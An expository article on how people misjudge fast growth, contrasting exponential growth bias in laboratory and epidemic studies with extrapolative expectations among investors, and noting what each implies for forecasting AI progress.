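# Over-extrapolation and exponential growth bias: which way people misjudge fast growth, and what it means for reading AI progress

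## Two opposite errors in judging growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, date the first published experiment on it to 1975, and psychologists and economists have since found it in guesses about savings, loans and epidemics. Research on financial markets describes what seems to be the opposite error, in which investors expect too much growth. Shleifer (2019) reports in *The Return of Survey Expectations* that surveyed investors raise their expectations after a good year, and the following year tends to disappoint them. Economists call beliefs that rise with recent growth or returns extrapolative expectations.

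Both errors can affect how people read progress in artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems increasingly help with the research that produces their successors, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out the conditions under which this feedback could make capabilities rise ever faster. People might miss such an acceleration if they underestimate compounding, or wrongly infer one if they project the latest burst of progress forward.

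### Four shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every period, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. Logistic growth is almost exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. In superexponential growth, the percentage gained each period rises.

| Growth | Example formula | Percentage growth rate | On a logarithmic scale |
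|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $A_t = A_0 + ct$ | falls | bends downward |
| Exponential | $A_t = A_0(1+g)^t$ | constant | straight line |
| Logistic | $A_t = K/(1+e^{-k(t-t_0)})$ | falls towards zero | nearly straight, then flattens |
| Superexponential | $A_t = A_0e^{0.05t^2}$ | rises | bends upward |

Here $A_0$ is the starting value, $c$ the fixed gain per period, $g$ the growth rate, $K$ the ceiling, $k$ the initial growth rate of the logistic curve and $t_0$ the date of its midpoint.

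Ord derives most of these shapes from one equation, $dA/dt = kA^r$, which relates the speed of growth to current size. With $r=0$, size doesn't affect speed, and growth is linear. With $r=1$, speed is proportional to size, and growth is exponential. With $r$ above 1, doubling the size more than doubles the speed, and growth is superexponential. Values between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential, such as quadratic growth at $r=\tfrac{1}{2}$. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, list the belief that all growth is either linear or exponential among the popular misconceptions. Another is that exponential growth is always fast, though a quantity that gains one percent a year also grows exponentially.

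When $r$ is above 1, the quantity in this equation goes to infinity at a finite date. Not all superexponential growth does this. The formula in the table comes from Ord's example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after that. If that pattern continues, the measure becomes enormous but stays finite on every date.

The logistic curve adds a braking term to exponential growth: $dA/dt = kA - kA^2/K$. While $A$ is small, the subtracted term is negligible, so the start looks exponential. Near the ceiling $K$, the two terms nearly cancel. The gain per period rises until the curve reaches its inflection point, at half the ceiling, and shrinks after that. The percentage growth rate, $k(1-A/K)$, falls from the very beginning and is down to half its initial value by the inflection point. Someone who tracks percentages could therefore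 in principle notice the slowdown well before someone who tracks absolute gains, though noisy data may hide it from both.

Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. At a constant growth rate $g$, it equals $\ln 2/\ln(1+g)$ periods. It stays fixed under exponential growth, lengthens under linear growth and shortens under superexponential growth. Small changes in doubling time have large effects. In a scenario that Schonger and Sele gave students, an epidemic starts with 974 cases. If cases double every eight days (about 9 percent growth a day), there are about 13,000 after a month. If they double every three days (26 percent), there are about a million. The usual shortcut for estimating doubling time, the rule of 72, divides 72 by the percentage growth rate. It works well for interest rates but gives too low a figure for very fast growth. At 50 percent, it gives 1.4 periods instead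 of 1.7.

A logarithmic scale spaces values by ratio, so the distance from 100 to 200 equals the distance from 200 to 400. Steady compounding appears as a straight line, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend. The scale also affects what people predict. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people underestimated epidemic growth most on linear charts.

The same progress can follow differently shaped curves on different measures, which matters a good deal for AI. Ord gives the example of chess. Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, are logarithms of a strength score whose ratios give the odds of one player beating another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and therefore roughly exponentially in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that some capability "grows exponentially" is incomplete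 unless the measure is specified.

### What each bias is a claim about

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define exponential growth bias as a tendency to linearize exponential functions when judging them by intuition. Levy and Tasoff locate the mistake in compounding, the growth that comes from earlier growth, and give it a number. In their model a person who hears that one dollar will grow at rate $i$ for $T$ periods expects it to become

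$$(1+\alpha i)^T + (1-\alpha)iT.$$

A person with $\alpha=1$ gets the correct answer, while one with $\alpha=0$ ignores compounding and just adds up the interest. Over ten years at 7 percent, the true gain is 97 percent, but a person with $\alpha=0$ expects 70 percent and one with $\alpha=0.5$ expects 76 percent.

In an older model, people continue a series as if they applied a constant growth factor that is too small, as earlier subjects had done according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. Forecasts in this model are too low even one period ahead, whereas in Levy and Tasoff's model people get the first period exactly right, because nothing has compounded yet. A difference in tasks may explain some of this. Savers usually know the interest rate, while someone continuing a series, like anyone forecasting a technology, has to work out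 the rate from the numbers.

Extrapolative expectations concern how people form a belief about the rate in the first place. A simple version is

$$\text{expected growth} = \bar g + \lambda\,(g_{\text{last}} - \bar g),$$

where $\bar g$ is the long-run average rate and $g_{\text{last}}$ the most recent one. Any $\lambda$ above zero makes the belief extrapolative. That alone is no mistake, since an unusually good period often does carry over into the next. The share that really carries over is the persistence of the series, and the forecaster errs by over-projecting only if $\lambda$ exceeds it. Shleifer describes stock analysts in just these terms. Firms with rapid past earnings growth do include more future stars than other firms do. Analysts expect more of them than there turn out to be.

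A person can over-extrapolate when choosing a growth rate and then neglect compounding when working out what that rate will produce, so the two biases are not direct opposites.

### One series, three forecasts

Suppose a series reads 100, 150, 240. It rose by 50 and then by 90, or by 50 percent and then by 60 percent. Here are three ways to continue it:

| Rule | Next value | Five periods ahead |
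|---|---|---|
| Add the last step, 90, again each time | 330 | 690 |
| Compound at the average rate, about 55 percent | 372 | about 2,140 |
| Let the rate keep rising: 70 percent, 80 percent and so on | 408 | about 5,860 |

If the underlying process compounds steadily, with some noise, then the move from 50 to 60 percent was only noise and the middle rule gives the sensible forecast. The first rule's forecast is 11 percent too low and the last rule's is about 10 percent too high. These errors grow over time, and five periods on, the first forecast is about a third of what it should be and the last is 2.7 times too large.

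Which forecasts count as errors depends on the process assumed to generate the series. If the growth rate really is climbing by ten points a period, 408 is right and steady compounding gives too low a figure. If the series has just reached the inflection point of a logistic curve, its steps have stopped growing, and linear extrapolation, which adds 90 again, is about the best anyone can do, because every S-curve is roughly straight there. A forecaster can't tell from three noisy values which case applies, and even much longer records often aren't enough.

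A forecaster can also misjudge three things in the example: the level the series will reach, its growth rate, and the change in that growth rate. The same person can overestimate one and underestimate another. Suppose someone treats the rise in growth from 50 to 60 percent as a trend and expects growth of 70, 80, 90, 100 and 110 percent over the next five periods. To estimate the final level, this person adds the percentages instead of compounding them. They sum to 450 percent, which takes the series from 240 to 1,320. Steady compounding would take it to about 2,140, so the estimate is almost 40 percent too low even though it assumes an acceleration that does not exist.

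Errors can also cancel. A forecaster may notice that the steps grew by 40, from 50 to 90, and assume the next step will be 130. That gives a forecast of 370, which is almost exactly right. But repeating the rule for five periods gives 1,290. One good short-range forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster has understood the process.

### Too low is not the same as too slow

People who say that forecasters "underestimate progress" often run together two complaints. One is about level: the forecast is below the outcome. The other is about reaction: the forecast moved too little when new information arrived. Kučinskas and Peters (2018), in *Measuring Biases in Expectation Formation*, separate the two in an equation. They write a forecast as a constant plus a response to each past surprise:

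$$F_t = b_0 + a_1\varepsilon_t + a_2\varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots$$

The constant $b_0$ represents a forecaster's consistent tendency to predict too high or too low. Each $a$ is the effect the forecaster expects a surprise $\varepsilon$ to have. The forecaster overreacts if $a$ is larger in size than the surprise's true effect, and underreacts if it is smaller.

The two errors, forecasting too high or too low and reacting too much or too little to new data, can combine in any way. In the series 100, 150, 240, growth is first 50 percent and then 60 percent. Judging by this record alone, the third value raises the average growth rate from 50 to about 55 percent, which justifies raising a forecast of growth by roughly five percentage points. A forecaster who expected 30 percent growth and now expects 45 has raised the estimate by three times that much, but the new forecast of 348 is still too low.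 Another forecaster expected 80 percent and still does after seeing the third value. This person has underreacted, but the forecast of 432 is too high.

Large upward revisions are also easy to misread as overreactions, because they can come from someone who habitually underestimates compounding. If a series starts with 100 and 150, a linear forecaster, who always adds the last step, predicts 250 for the fourth value. After seeing a third value of 240, this person predicts 330, a jump of 80. A forecaster who compounds at the average rate goes from about 338 to 372, a rise of only 34. But if the third value had been 225, exactly what 50 percent growth implied, the linear forecaster would still have moved from 250 to 300. So 50 of the 80 points are catching up with growth that this person should have expected, and only 30 are a response to the news, slightly fewer than the 34 it warranted.

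Economists test for overreaction and underreaction by comparing each forecast revision with the forecast error that follows. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) defines that error as the outcome minus the current forecast. If people raise their forecasts and outcomes still tend to be higher, they raised them too little; if outcomes tend to be lower, they raised them too much. By this test, the linear forecaster, who jumped to 330 when about 372 was coming, underreacted, as the breakdown above suggests.

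The test can give the wrong answer because, as Kučinskas and Peters show, people can overreact to recent news while underreacting to older news, and a single summary figure may combine the two. Kučinskas and Peters also found that participants in an American survey of professional forecasters both underreacted to shocks that affected everyone's inflation forecasts and overreacted to shocks specific to individual forecasters, which may be private information or noise.

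### Three positions

Underestimation may be the more common error. On this view, people grasp compounding poorly, whether in numbers or on charts, so their forecasts of fast-growing quantities will mostly be too low. Knowing about the bias may not help much, since most of Schonger and Sele's students expected their fellow participants to guess too low. For AI, this would make missing an acceleration the more likely mistake.

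The rival view is that people more often overestimate future growth, at least outside laboratory tasks in which the experimenter has guaranteed that growth will continue. On this view, people typically mistake a good run for the new normal, or for the start of even faster growth. Forecasts can exceed even exponential growth. Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012), in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*, analysed a market in which participants' own forecasts set the price of an asset. In several groups, the price grew roughly exponentially and then faster than exponentially, rising far above the value that participants could have calculated. Markets are a special case, though, because optimistic forecasts help produce the price rise they predict, whereas a forecast of a benchmark score has much less effect on the score.

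The third position is that both errors come from one habit: people mostly expect the next step to be the same size as the last. Their forecasts are then too low while the steps are growing, as they do under compounding, and too high once an S-curve passes its inflection point and the steps shrink. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) reports a similar sequence in economic forecasts, where extrapolation produces a delayed overreaction if the effects of a shock build up slowly before they fade, and an immediate one if the effects are largest at the start. If this position is right, the direction of the error depends less on who is forecasting than on where the series is on its curve.

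## The case that people underestimate compounding growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue fast-growing series by intuition. A typical series, which might represent an index of pollution, was 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five successive years. It grows by a factor of about 2.7 every year, so five years later it would reach about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of the participants gave less than half the correct value on such problems, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

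Wagenaar and Sagaria modeled these answers as growth by a constant factor that is too small. Timmers and Wagenaar restated the model two years later in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. In this model, if the true yearly growth factor is $e^b$, people continue the series as if it were $\alpha e^{\beta b}$. Here $\beta$ is the share of the exponent they take into account, and $\alpha$ is their general readiness to name large numbers. An accurate forecaster has $\alpha=\beta=1$. For most participants in 1975, $\beta$ was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs. In the series above, $b$ is 1, so someone with $\beta=0.2$ and $\alpha=1$ expects the index to grow by 22 percent a year instead of 172 percent, and to reach about 400 after five years.

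The most direct evidence for this model comes from people who made forecasts one year at a time. They multiplied by the same factor at every step, and that factor was too small by the same amount as the one implied by forecasting the final year directly.

Students' estimates of exponential growth got worse when they saw more data. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth, for instance from 3 to 148, as three, five or seven numbers. Answers were about three times higher with three numbers than with seven. Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when the same stretch contains more numbers. The result also counts against the psychologist G. V. Jones's rival account, in which people fit the simplest polynomial through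 the points. For the series from 3 to 148, that method gives 737 with three points and 4,035 with seven, so more data should have raised the answers.

These experiments are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. In the 1978 study, students had 20 seconds for each problem, the groups had only 16 to 21 members, and the quantities grew by a factor of 2.7 to 5 every year, a rate that few things outside a laboratory sustain for long. The fitted answers also don't clearly show what rule people were using. For series of five numbers, the fit gives about 440 where the correct value was 8,100, and about 10,400 where it was 1.8 million. Someone who kept adding the last yearly increase would have answered 520 and 12,500. Because linear forecasting would give such similar answers, the case that people used a constant growth factor rests mainly on the year-by-year forecasts. Timmers and Wagenaar themselves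 suspected that rising series were too difficult for everyone. If so, the tiny values of $\beta$ may show little more than that people gave up on estimating the rate and picked a fairly large number. The experiments still show that intuitive answers about very fast growth are far too low, whichever rule produces them.

The wording of the question also matters a good deal. Timmers and Wagenaar reversed the series, so that an index fell from 22,026 to 403 and was on its way to 3. (Population growth looks like this when measured in square miles per person.) The median $\beta$ rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of students were about right. Other students, who were asked when a falling index would reach a given level, did better still. Schonger and Sele's *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020) reports a similar result for a rising quantity.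 When participants were asked how long an outbreak would take to reach a million cases, their median answer was 30 days, which is correct. Apparently, people who would greatly underestimate how large a quantity will become can still estimate well when it will reach a given size.

### Curves on a chart

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, measured how 521 people extended linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. They varied the noise in the data, the scale of the vertical axis, and whether people answered by pointing or by giving a number. People extended linear trends precisely and with almost no bias, but they underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. A general dislike of large numbers, or an expectation that every trend will fade, can't easily explain this result, because either should also make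 people go too low on straight lines. A more selective caution could explain it, if people trust a straight line to continue but doubt a steepening curve.

The noise matters because real measurements always contain some. Chart design matters too, although *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) notes that studies conflict on whether linear or logarithmic scales cause more errors.

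A chart can also hide growth by showing it next to something bigger. In early 2020, the British epidemic looked flat on any chart that included Italy's, which was further along, even though the two curves had similar shapes. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested this effect by showing 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary outbreak and asking for the number of cases on day 30. The correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. The vertical axis ended either at 1,000, which suited the data shown, or at 10,000, as it would if the chart had to fit a more advanced outbreak. With the taller axis and a linear scale, all the data sat in the bottom tenth of the chart, and this version produced the largest underestimates for the faster outbreaks. On logarithmic charts, the height of the axis made no difference, and estimates for the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average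 of 31 percent a day, were close to correct.

Daily growth in these imaginary outbreaks fell from 100 percent at the start to between 22 and 29 percent by day 30, so a person who expected the slowdown to continue would have been right. People still guessed too low on most charts. But they answered in April 2020, when lockdowns were slowing the real outbreaks in the news, and some may have expected a sharper slowdown than the researchers had built in.

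### When growth is random

The evidence so far concerns growth that is steady or at least smooth. In *Hidden skewness*, Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016) studied how people judge random growth. In one experiment, an asset started at 10,000 and either gained 70 percent or lost 60 percent in each of twelve periods, with equal probability. Participants chose one of five ranges for the final value and won €20 if a simulated run ended in that range.

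The best bet was the lowest range, up to 6,400, which wins 80 percent of the time. Only 6 percent of participants chose it. The most popular choice, with 43 percent, was the range from 12,800 to 19,200.

A gain of 70 percent followed by a loss of 60 percent multiplies the value by $1.7\times0.4=0.68$. A run with six of each, in any order, ends at $10{,}000\times0.68^6\approx989$. This is the median, so an investor is as likely to end above it as below. The mean is far higher, at $10{,}000\times1.05^{12}\approx17{,}960$, because the average change per period is a gain of 5 percent. A few very lucky runs account for the difference, since twelve gains in a row would turn 10,000 into 5.8 million. Participants bet as if the typical result were near the mean.

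Ensthaler and colleagues trace this to people adding percentages when they should multiply, the same habit that makes them underestimate steady growth. Someone who adds twelve average gains of 5 percent expects 16,000. That falls in the same betting range as the mean, so the bets alone can't show whether people added the percentages or confused the mean with the median. To test their explanation, Ensthaler and colleagues gave 127 students assets for which adding percentages produces errors of different sizes and directions. Each asset starts at 100 and runs for twelve periods.

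| Equally likely changes per period | True median | Answer from adding percentages |
|---|---|---|
| +2.5% or +7.5% | 179 | 160 |
| +10% or +80% | 6,025 | 640 |
| −30% or +40% | 89 | 160 |
| −60% or +70% | 10 | 160 |

The students' errors followed this pattern. They tended to underestimate the median when growth was fast and always positive, and about 90 percent of them overestimated it in the treatments with large swings.

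This makes it harder to predict from the bias alone whether a forecast will be too high or too low. People who neglect compounding forecast too low when a quantity climbs steadily, but they overestimate the typical outcome when gains alternate with heavy losses, because they miss how much a large loss undoes. A technological record, such as the best score so far on a benchmark, cannot fall, so it resembles the first two rows of the table more than the last two. The fortunes of a single company or research programme could easily resemble the last two.

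### Is it a mistake to expect a slowdown?

In most of these tasks, the experimenter generates the data from an exponential or near-exponential formula and scores people against the formula's next values. This is a weakness because fast growth in the real world usually slows. Schonger and Sele note that most or all of the phenomena they list as exponential, from epidemics to new technologies, eventually reach some limit, so logistic models may fit better in the long run. People who have seen many steep curves flatten have good reason to forecast a little below the next one. Trend damping, the habit of forecasting below a rising trend line, would then be a sensible adaptation that the experiments wrongly count as bias.

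The experimenters tried to rule this out. Wagenaar and Timmers asked what value the series would reach if the process "goes on uninhibited", and the earlier study of falling series set a similar condition. But the students had only 20 or 30 seconds per problem, and it isn't clear how seriously they took such a phrase, especially if they habitually expect a slowdown without noticing.

Questions about past growth avoid the difficulty, because a future slowdown cannot affect it. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) asked Americans in late March 2020 how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. The average guesses formed almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7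 percent.

The result fits exponential growth bias, but it could also have arisen because people who don't remember the figures may give similar guesses for every day, which would also make the early guesses too high and the late ones too low. Conservatives' guesses also formed a flatter curve than liberals'. The arithmetic is the same for both groups, so some of the flatness probably came from what people had heard about the epidemic. A follow-up study at least partly supports the growth bias explanation. Lammers and colleagues told some participants that people often wrongly imagine a steady increase and that cases were doubling every three days. These participants' guesses about the past week then curved upward more than those of other participants, and they supported social distancing more strongly.

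Experiments can also remove doubt about future growth by stating the growth rate. Mother Jones (2009) reports one in which people estimated how large an economy would be after growing by 5 percent a year for 25 years. Around 90 percent guessed below the correct answer, which is 3.4 times its original size. In Schonger and Sele's epidemic scenario, students were told that 974 cases were growing by 26 percent a day. Their median answer for day 30 was 15,000, but the correct answer is about a million. Adding 26 percent of the original figure every day would give about 8,600, so the median answer was much closer to the result without compounding than to the correct one.

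Other students were told that the same outbreak doubled every three days, and their median answer was 256,000. When the doubling time was eight days, the median was 15,000, slightly above the correct answer of about 13,000. Difficulty with the calculation explains the gap better than an expected slowdown does, because people can do repeated doubling in their heads but not thirty multiplications by 1.26. If the students had been allowing for a slowdown, it is hard to see why they would have allowed for so much less of it when the same growth was given as a doubling time.

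The last of the coronavirus studies also suggests that people underestimate compounding growth. Lammers and colleagues told all participants the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then asked for the number 15 days later. Some participants answered directly. Others first estimated four intermediate values, three days apart, and their final answers were 173 percent higher. The extra steps gave no new information about the epidemic, so a considered belief that it would slow probably doesn't explain why the direct answers were too low. However, the steps may have hinted that the doubling would continue. Estimating year by year had not helped in Wagenaar's experiments, where people had to work out the growth factor themselves.

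Schonger and Sele also asked about a change in the growth rate, which few of these experiments do. Students estimated how many cases would be prevented in 30 days if measures such as hand-washing cut daily growth from 26 to 9 percent. The correct answer is about 985,000, almost the entire outbreak. Among students who saw this question first, 66 percent gave a number smaller than the difference between their later forecasts for the two rates. When growth was described in doubling times, 76 percent did. Most of them therefore underestimated the effect of the change by more than their errors with compounding would explain. People might misjudge a rise in the growth rate in the same way, but the students were only asked about a fall.

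Evidence from stated rates and past cases shows that people do underestimate compounding growth, and that a reasonable expectation of slower growth doesn't fully explain the error. This evidence doesn't establish how often forecasts of real quantities turn out too low, because that also depends on how long the growth lasts. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, the median guess of 15,000 cases was too low by a factor of more than 60. If only 16,000 people could have caught the disease, the outbreak would have levelled off just below that number within the month, and the same guess would have been nearly right.

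## The case that people project recent growth too far: investors

Investors seem to expect too much from stocks after prices have risen, which is the opposite of the mistake people make in the laboratory. One difference is that investors have to judge how long growth will last, while in the laboratory an experimenter decides.

Much of the evidence comes from Greenwood and Shleifer's *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), which uses six American surveys that together run from 1963 to 2011. The respondents range from ordinary investors polled by Gallup to the chief financial officers (CFOs) of large companies. One series classifies more than 120 investment newsletters as optimistic or pessimistic.

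| Survey | Readings | Variation explained by the past year's return | Correlation with money flowing into stock funds | Change in next year's return per extra point expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, individual investors | 135 | 61% | 0.69 | −2.0 (t = −1.4) |
| CFOs | 42 | 13% | 0.71 | −2.1 (t = −0.7) |
| American Association of Individual Investors | 294 | 14% | 0.42 | −1.7 (t = −0.9) |
| Newsletters | 588 | 19% | 0.20 | −1.5 (t = −2.3) |
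| Shiller, wealthy individuals | 132 | 0% | 0.51 | −0.6 (t = −0.2) |
| Michigan, consumers | 22 | 19% | 0.40 | −8.1 (t = −4.0) |

Surveys of very different people move together, which they would not do if the answers were noise. The correlation between two surveys averages 0.43 and reaches 0.77 for Gallup's investors and the CFOs. The only negative correlations involve the very short Michigan series. People also acted on their answers, putting more money into stock funds when expectations were high.

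Expectations rose with past returns, but the link was much stronger in some surveys than in others. Returns over the previous twelve months explain most of the movement in the Gallup survey and almost none in Shiller's. Shiller's respondents were more optimistic when prices were high relative to dividends, which reflects a longer run of past gains. Once Greenwood and Shleifer account for past returns and the price level, earnings growth and unemployment explain little of the remaining movement in most of the surveys.

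The investors and CFOs in these surveys also expected only a small part of an unusual year's return to carry over. A 20 percent rise in the market over a year raised the expected return of Gallup's investors by about 1.8 percentage points. The CFOs' answers imply an increase of only about 0.6 points. In the simple formula for extrapolative expectations, the share that people expect to carry over, $\lambda$, is therefore about 0.09 for Gallup's investors and 0.03 for the CFOs.

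### How far back investors look

The simple formula uses only the latest period. Greenwood and Shleifer also estimate a version with a longer memory, in which people average past returns and give older ones less weight:

$$\text{expected return}_t = a + b\sum_{j=0}^{k} w_j R_{t-j}, \qquad w_j=\frac{\theta^{\,j}}{\sum_{i=0}^{k}\theta^{\,i}}.$$

Here $R_{t-j}$ is the stock market's return $j$ quarters ago, and $b$ is the strength of the response to past returns. The number $\theta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly returns lose weight as they age. With $\theta=0.9$, a return from a year ago counts for 66 percent as much as the latest one, compared with 6 percent when $\theta=0.5$.

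The average estimate is 0.56, meaning that a quarter's return keeps 56% of its influence from one quarter to the next and loses about nine-tenths of it within a year. Estimates for individual surveys range from 0.33 to 0.92. The Gallup estimate is 0.77, so investors in that survey give older returns more weight than those in most of the others. The estimate based on flows into stock funds is similar, at 0.65.

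### Were the investors wrong?

To check whether these investors were extrapolating too much, we can compare the surveys with the expected returns that financial economists calculate from market data. The best-known measure is the ratio of dividends to prices, because high ratios have tended to precede high returns. Standard models predict a perfect positive correlation between such measures and investors' answers. The Gallup answers instead have a correlation of −0.33 with the dividend ratio and −0.57 with a composite that adds several interest rates. The newsletters correlate slightly positively with the composite, and most surveys show no clear relation to a measure based on consumption and wealth, but none of the surveys comes close to a perfect positive correlation.

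Later returns are the more direct test, but the evidence from them is weaker than often suggested. The last column of the table shows how much the following year's return, minus the risk-free interest rate, changed for each extra percentage point that people expected. All six estimates are negative, but an estimate is usually considered distinguishable from zero only if its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is above about 2 or below about -2. Only the estimates for the newsletters and the Michigan survey meet this threshold, and the Michigan estimate is based on 22 readings within five years.

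Over three years, the negative relation between expected and later returns is clear for the Gallup survey, the newsletters and an index that combines these two with a third survey. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the index is not independent of the surveys it combines, and the Gallup data from 1996 to 2011 contain only about five separate three-year periods. It is safer to conclude that high expectations were unjustified than that they reliably signaled low returns. For Gallup's investors and the newsletters, the data reject the idea that an extra percentage point of expected return brought an extra point of actual return.

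The economist John Cochrane has questioned whether investors' survey answers are forecasts. Someone who dreads a crash might give bad outcomes extra weight because losses would hurt more then, so the answer would mix a belief with an attitude to risk. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2020), in *Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments?*, found a way to test this. If people weight every outcome by how much they would value an extra dollar in it, the expected return on stocks must equal the risk-free interest rate. Otherwise they could gain by moving money between stocks and safe bonds. So if Cochrane's hypothesis is right, people asked about stocks should in effect report the yield on government bonds.

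Expected stock returns instead exceeded government bond yields by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the survey and period. The hypothesis also failed for 23 of 28 series in a stricter test, which also checks whether the gap varies predictably over time. A milder version, in which fear only lowers the answers somewhat, fails too, because expected returns were about right on average.

Adam and colleagues find that investors who extrapolate are too optimistic about as often as they are too pessimistic, so their forecasts are not too high on the whole. Their mistake is in how they react to the market, because they expect too much after it rises and too little after it falls.

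Adam and colleagues also weaken part of the case for extrapolation. When they subtract the risk-free rate from expected returns, high stock prices are less strongly linked to high expectations. Among the professional investors in Shiller's surveys, the link is mostly negative, so they tended to expect lower returns over the risk-free rate when stocks were expensive.

### From good news to a bubble

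Even a modest tendency to extrapolate can have large effects if people's purchases move the price they are extrapolating. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation and bubbles*, work this out in a model. An asset will make one payment after 50 quarters, and news about the size of the payment arrives every quarter. Fundamental traders, who make up 30 percent of the market, compare the price with the value implied by the news. The other 70 percent are extrapolators, whose enthusiasm $X$ is a weighted average of past price changes. Each new price change updates it:

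$$X_{t+1}=\theta X_t+(1-\theta)(P_t-P_{t-1}), \qquad \theta=0.9.$$

Extrapolators give this growth signal 90 percent of the weight in their decisions and the other 10 percent to the comparison of price and value that fundamental traders use. Nobody can sell borrowed shares to bet on a fall in price.

In the paper's main example there is no news for ten quarters. Four pieces of good news then raise the expected payment by 2, 4, 6 and 6, and after that there is no more news. The table follows the price through the model's equations, with every extrapolator keeping to exactly the same weights. (In the full model the weights waver a little, which barely affects this example.)

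| Quarter | News | Enthusiasm $X$ | Fundamental value | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 11 | +2 | 0.9 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 12 | +4 | 1.1 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| 13 | +6 | 1.5 | 78.7 | 80.4 |
| 14 | +6 | 2.2 | 85.6 | 93.3 |
| 15 | 0 | 3.3 | 86.5 | 103.9 |
| 17 | 0 | 4.3 | 88.3 | 115.4 |
| 18 | 0 | 4.3 | 89.2 | 116.1 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.3 | 91.0 | 108.8 |
| 22 | 0 | 1.6 | 92.8 | 95.3 |
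| 23 | 0 | 0.7 | 93.7 | 93.4 |

Fundamental value rises by 0.9 a quarter even without news, because less risk remains as the payment gets closer. In quarter 11 the good news lifts price and value equally, since extrapolators have not yet seen an unusual price change. By quarter 12 they have seen one and want more shares. Fundamental traders sell to them, which keeps the price only 0.3 above value.

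In quarter 13 the price is so high that fundamental traders have sold everything and left. This removes most of the resistance to further increases. While everyone is in the market, one extra unit of enthusiasm raises the price by

$$\frac{0.7\times0.9}{0.3+0.7\times0.1}\approx1.7.$$

The top of the fraction is the extrapolators' weight on growth, and the bottom is the weight that all traders together put on value. Without the fundamental traders, the 0.3 disappears and the figure rises to 9.

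The news in quarter 14 is as good as in quarter 13, but the price rises by 12.9, compared with 8.2 the quarter before. Percentage growth has climbed every quarter since the good news began, from about 4.5 to 16 percent. On a chart this would look like superexponential growth, but part of the acceleration comes from traders reacting to earlier price rises.

After the news stops, the price rises for four more quarters, gaining another 23 points, because the latest increases are still larger than the ones they replace in the extrapolators' average. But each increase is smaller than the one before. By quarter 18 the price is barely moving and the extrapolators' enthusiasm has begun to fade, so the price drops. Falling prices reduce their enthusiasm further, and by quarter 23 the price is close enough to value for fundamental traders to return.

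In the model in *X-CAPM* (Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2014), rational traders reduce their holdings only mildly when extrapolators make the market overpriced. These traders know exactly how extrapolators think, so they realise that recent gains will keep extrapolators buying for a while and that an overpriced market need not do badly in the near future. If half the investors extrapolate and half are rational, yearly price changes in one version of the model are about 30 percent more variable than with rational investors alone.

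These models show that extrapolation can turn a few pieces of good news into a run-up and a reversal, but not that real bubbles start this way. The results also depend on the numbers chosen. The example uses a memory of 0.9, which is much longer than the average of 0.56 that Greenwood and Shleifer estimate, although both values are derived from investor surveys. A shorter memory makes the model's bubbles larger but briefer.

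### Single stocks and houses

Individual stocks provide far more cases to study than the stock market as a whole, which has had only a handful of booms. Da, Huang and Jin (2018), in *Extrapolative Beliefs in the Cross-Section*, used data from Forcerank, a website where people competed to rank ten stocks by how well they would do, usually over the next week. Players favoured stocks that had recently done well. A stock's return four weeks earlier had only about 9 percent as much influence on its rank as its return in the latest week. Losses influenced rankings more than gains did, and for longer. Financial professionals relied less on past returns than other players did, but took account of returns from further back.

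The stocks that players ranked high also went on to do worse than the ones they ranked low. Buying the low-ranked stocks and selling the high-ranked ones would have earned about 0.07 percent a day, or nearly 18 percent a year, after adjusting for standard risk factors and the tendency of stocks to reverse over short periods. Da and colleagues then used the players' weights to predict how they would have ranked stocks the site never covered. Among those stocks too, high predicted ranks were followed by low returns, so the result doesn't depend on which stocks Forcerank chose.

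This is stronger evidence of a mistake than the market surveys provide, but the contest rankings show the direction of people's beliefs better than their strength. Players had to rank the stocks even if they saw almost no difference between them, so a very faint preference for recent winners would show up as clearly as a firm conviction.

Evidence from house buyers complicates this case. Karl Case, Robert Shiller and Anne Thompson surveyed Americans who had just bought homes in four counties, first in 1988 and then every year from 2003. *What Have They Been Thinking?* (Shiller and Thompson, 2022) covers the surveys through 2021, with 7,699 replies. Buyers knew how prices had been moving. The share who said that local prices were "rising rapidly" correlated at 0.75 with the actual change over the past year.

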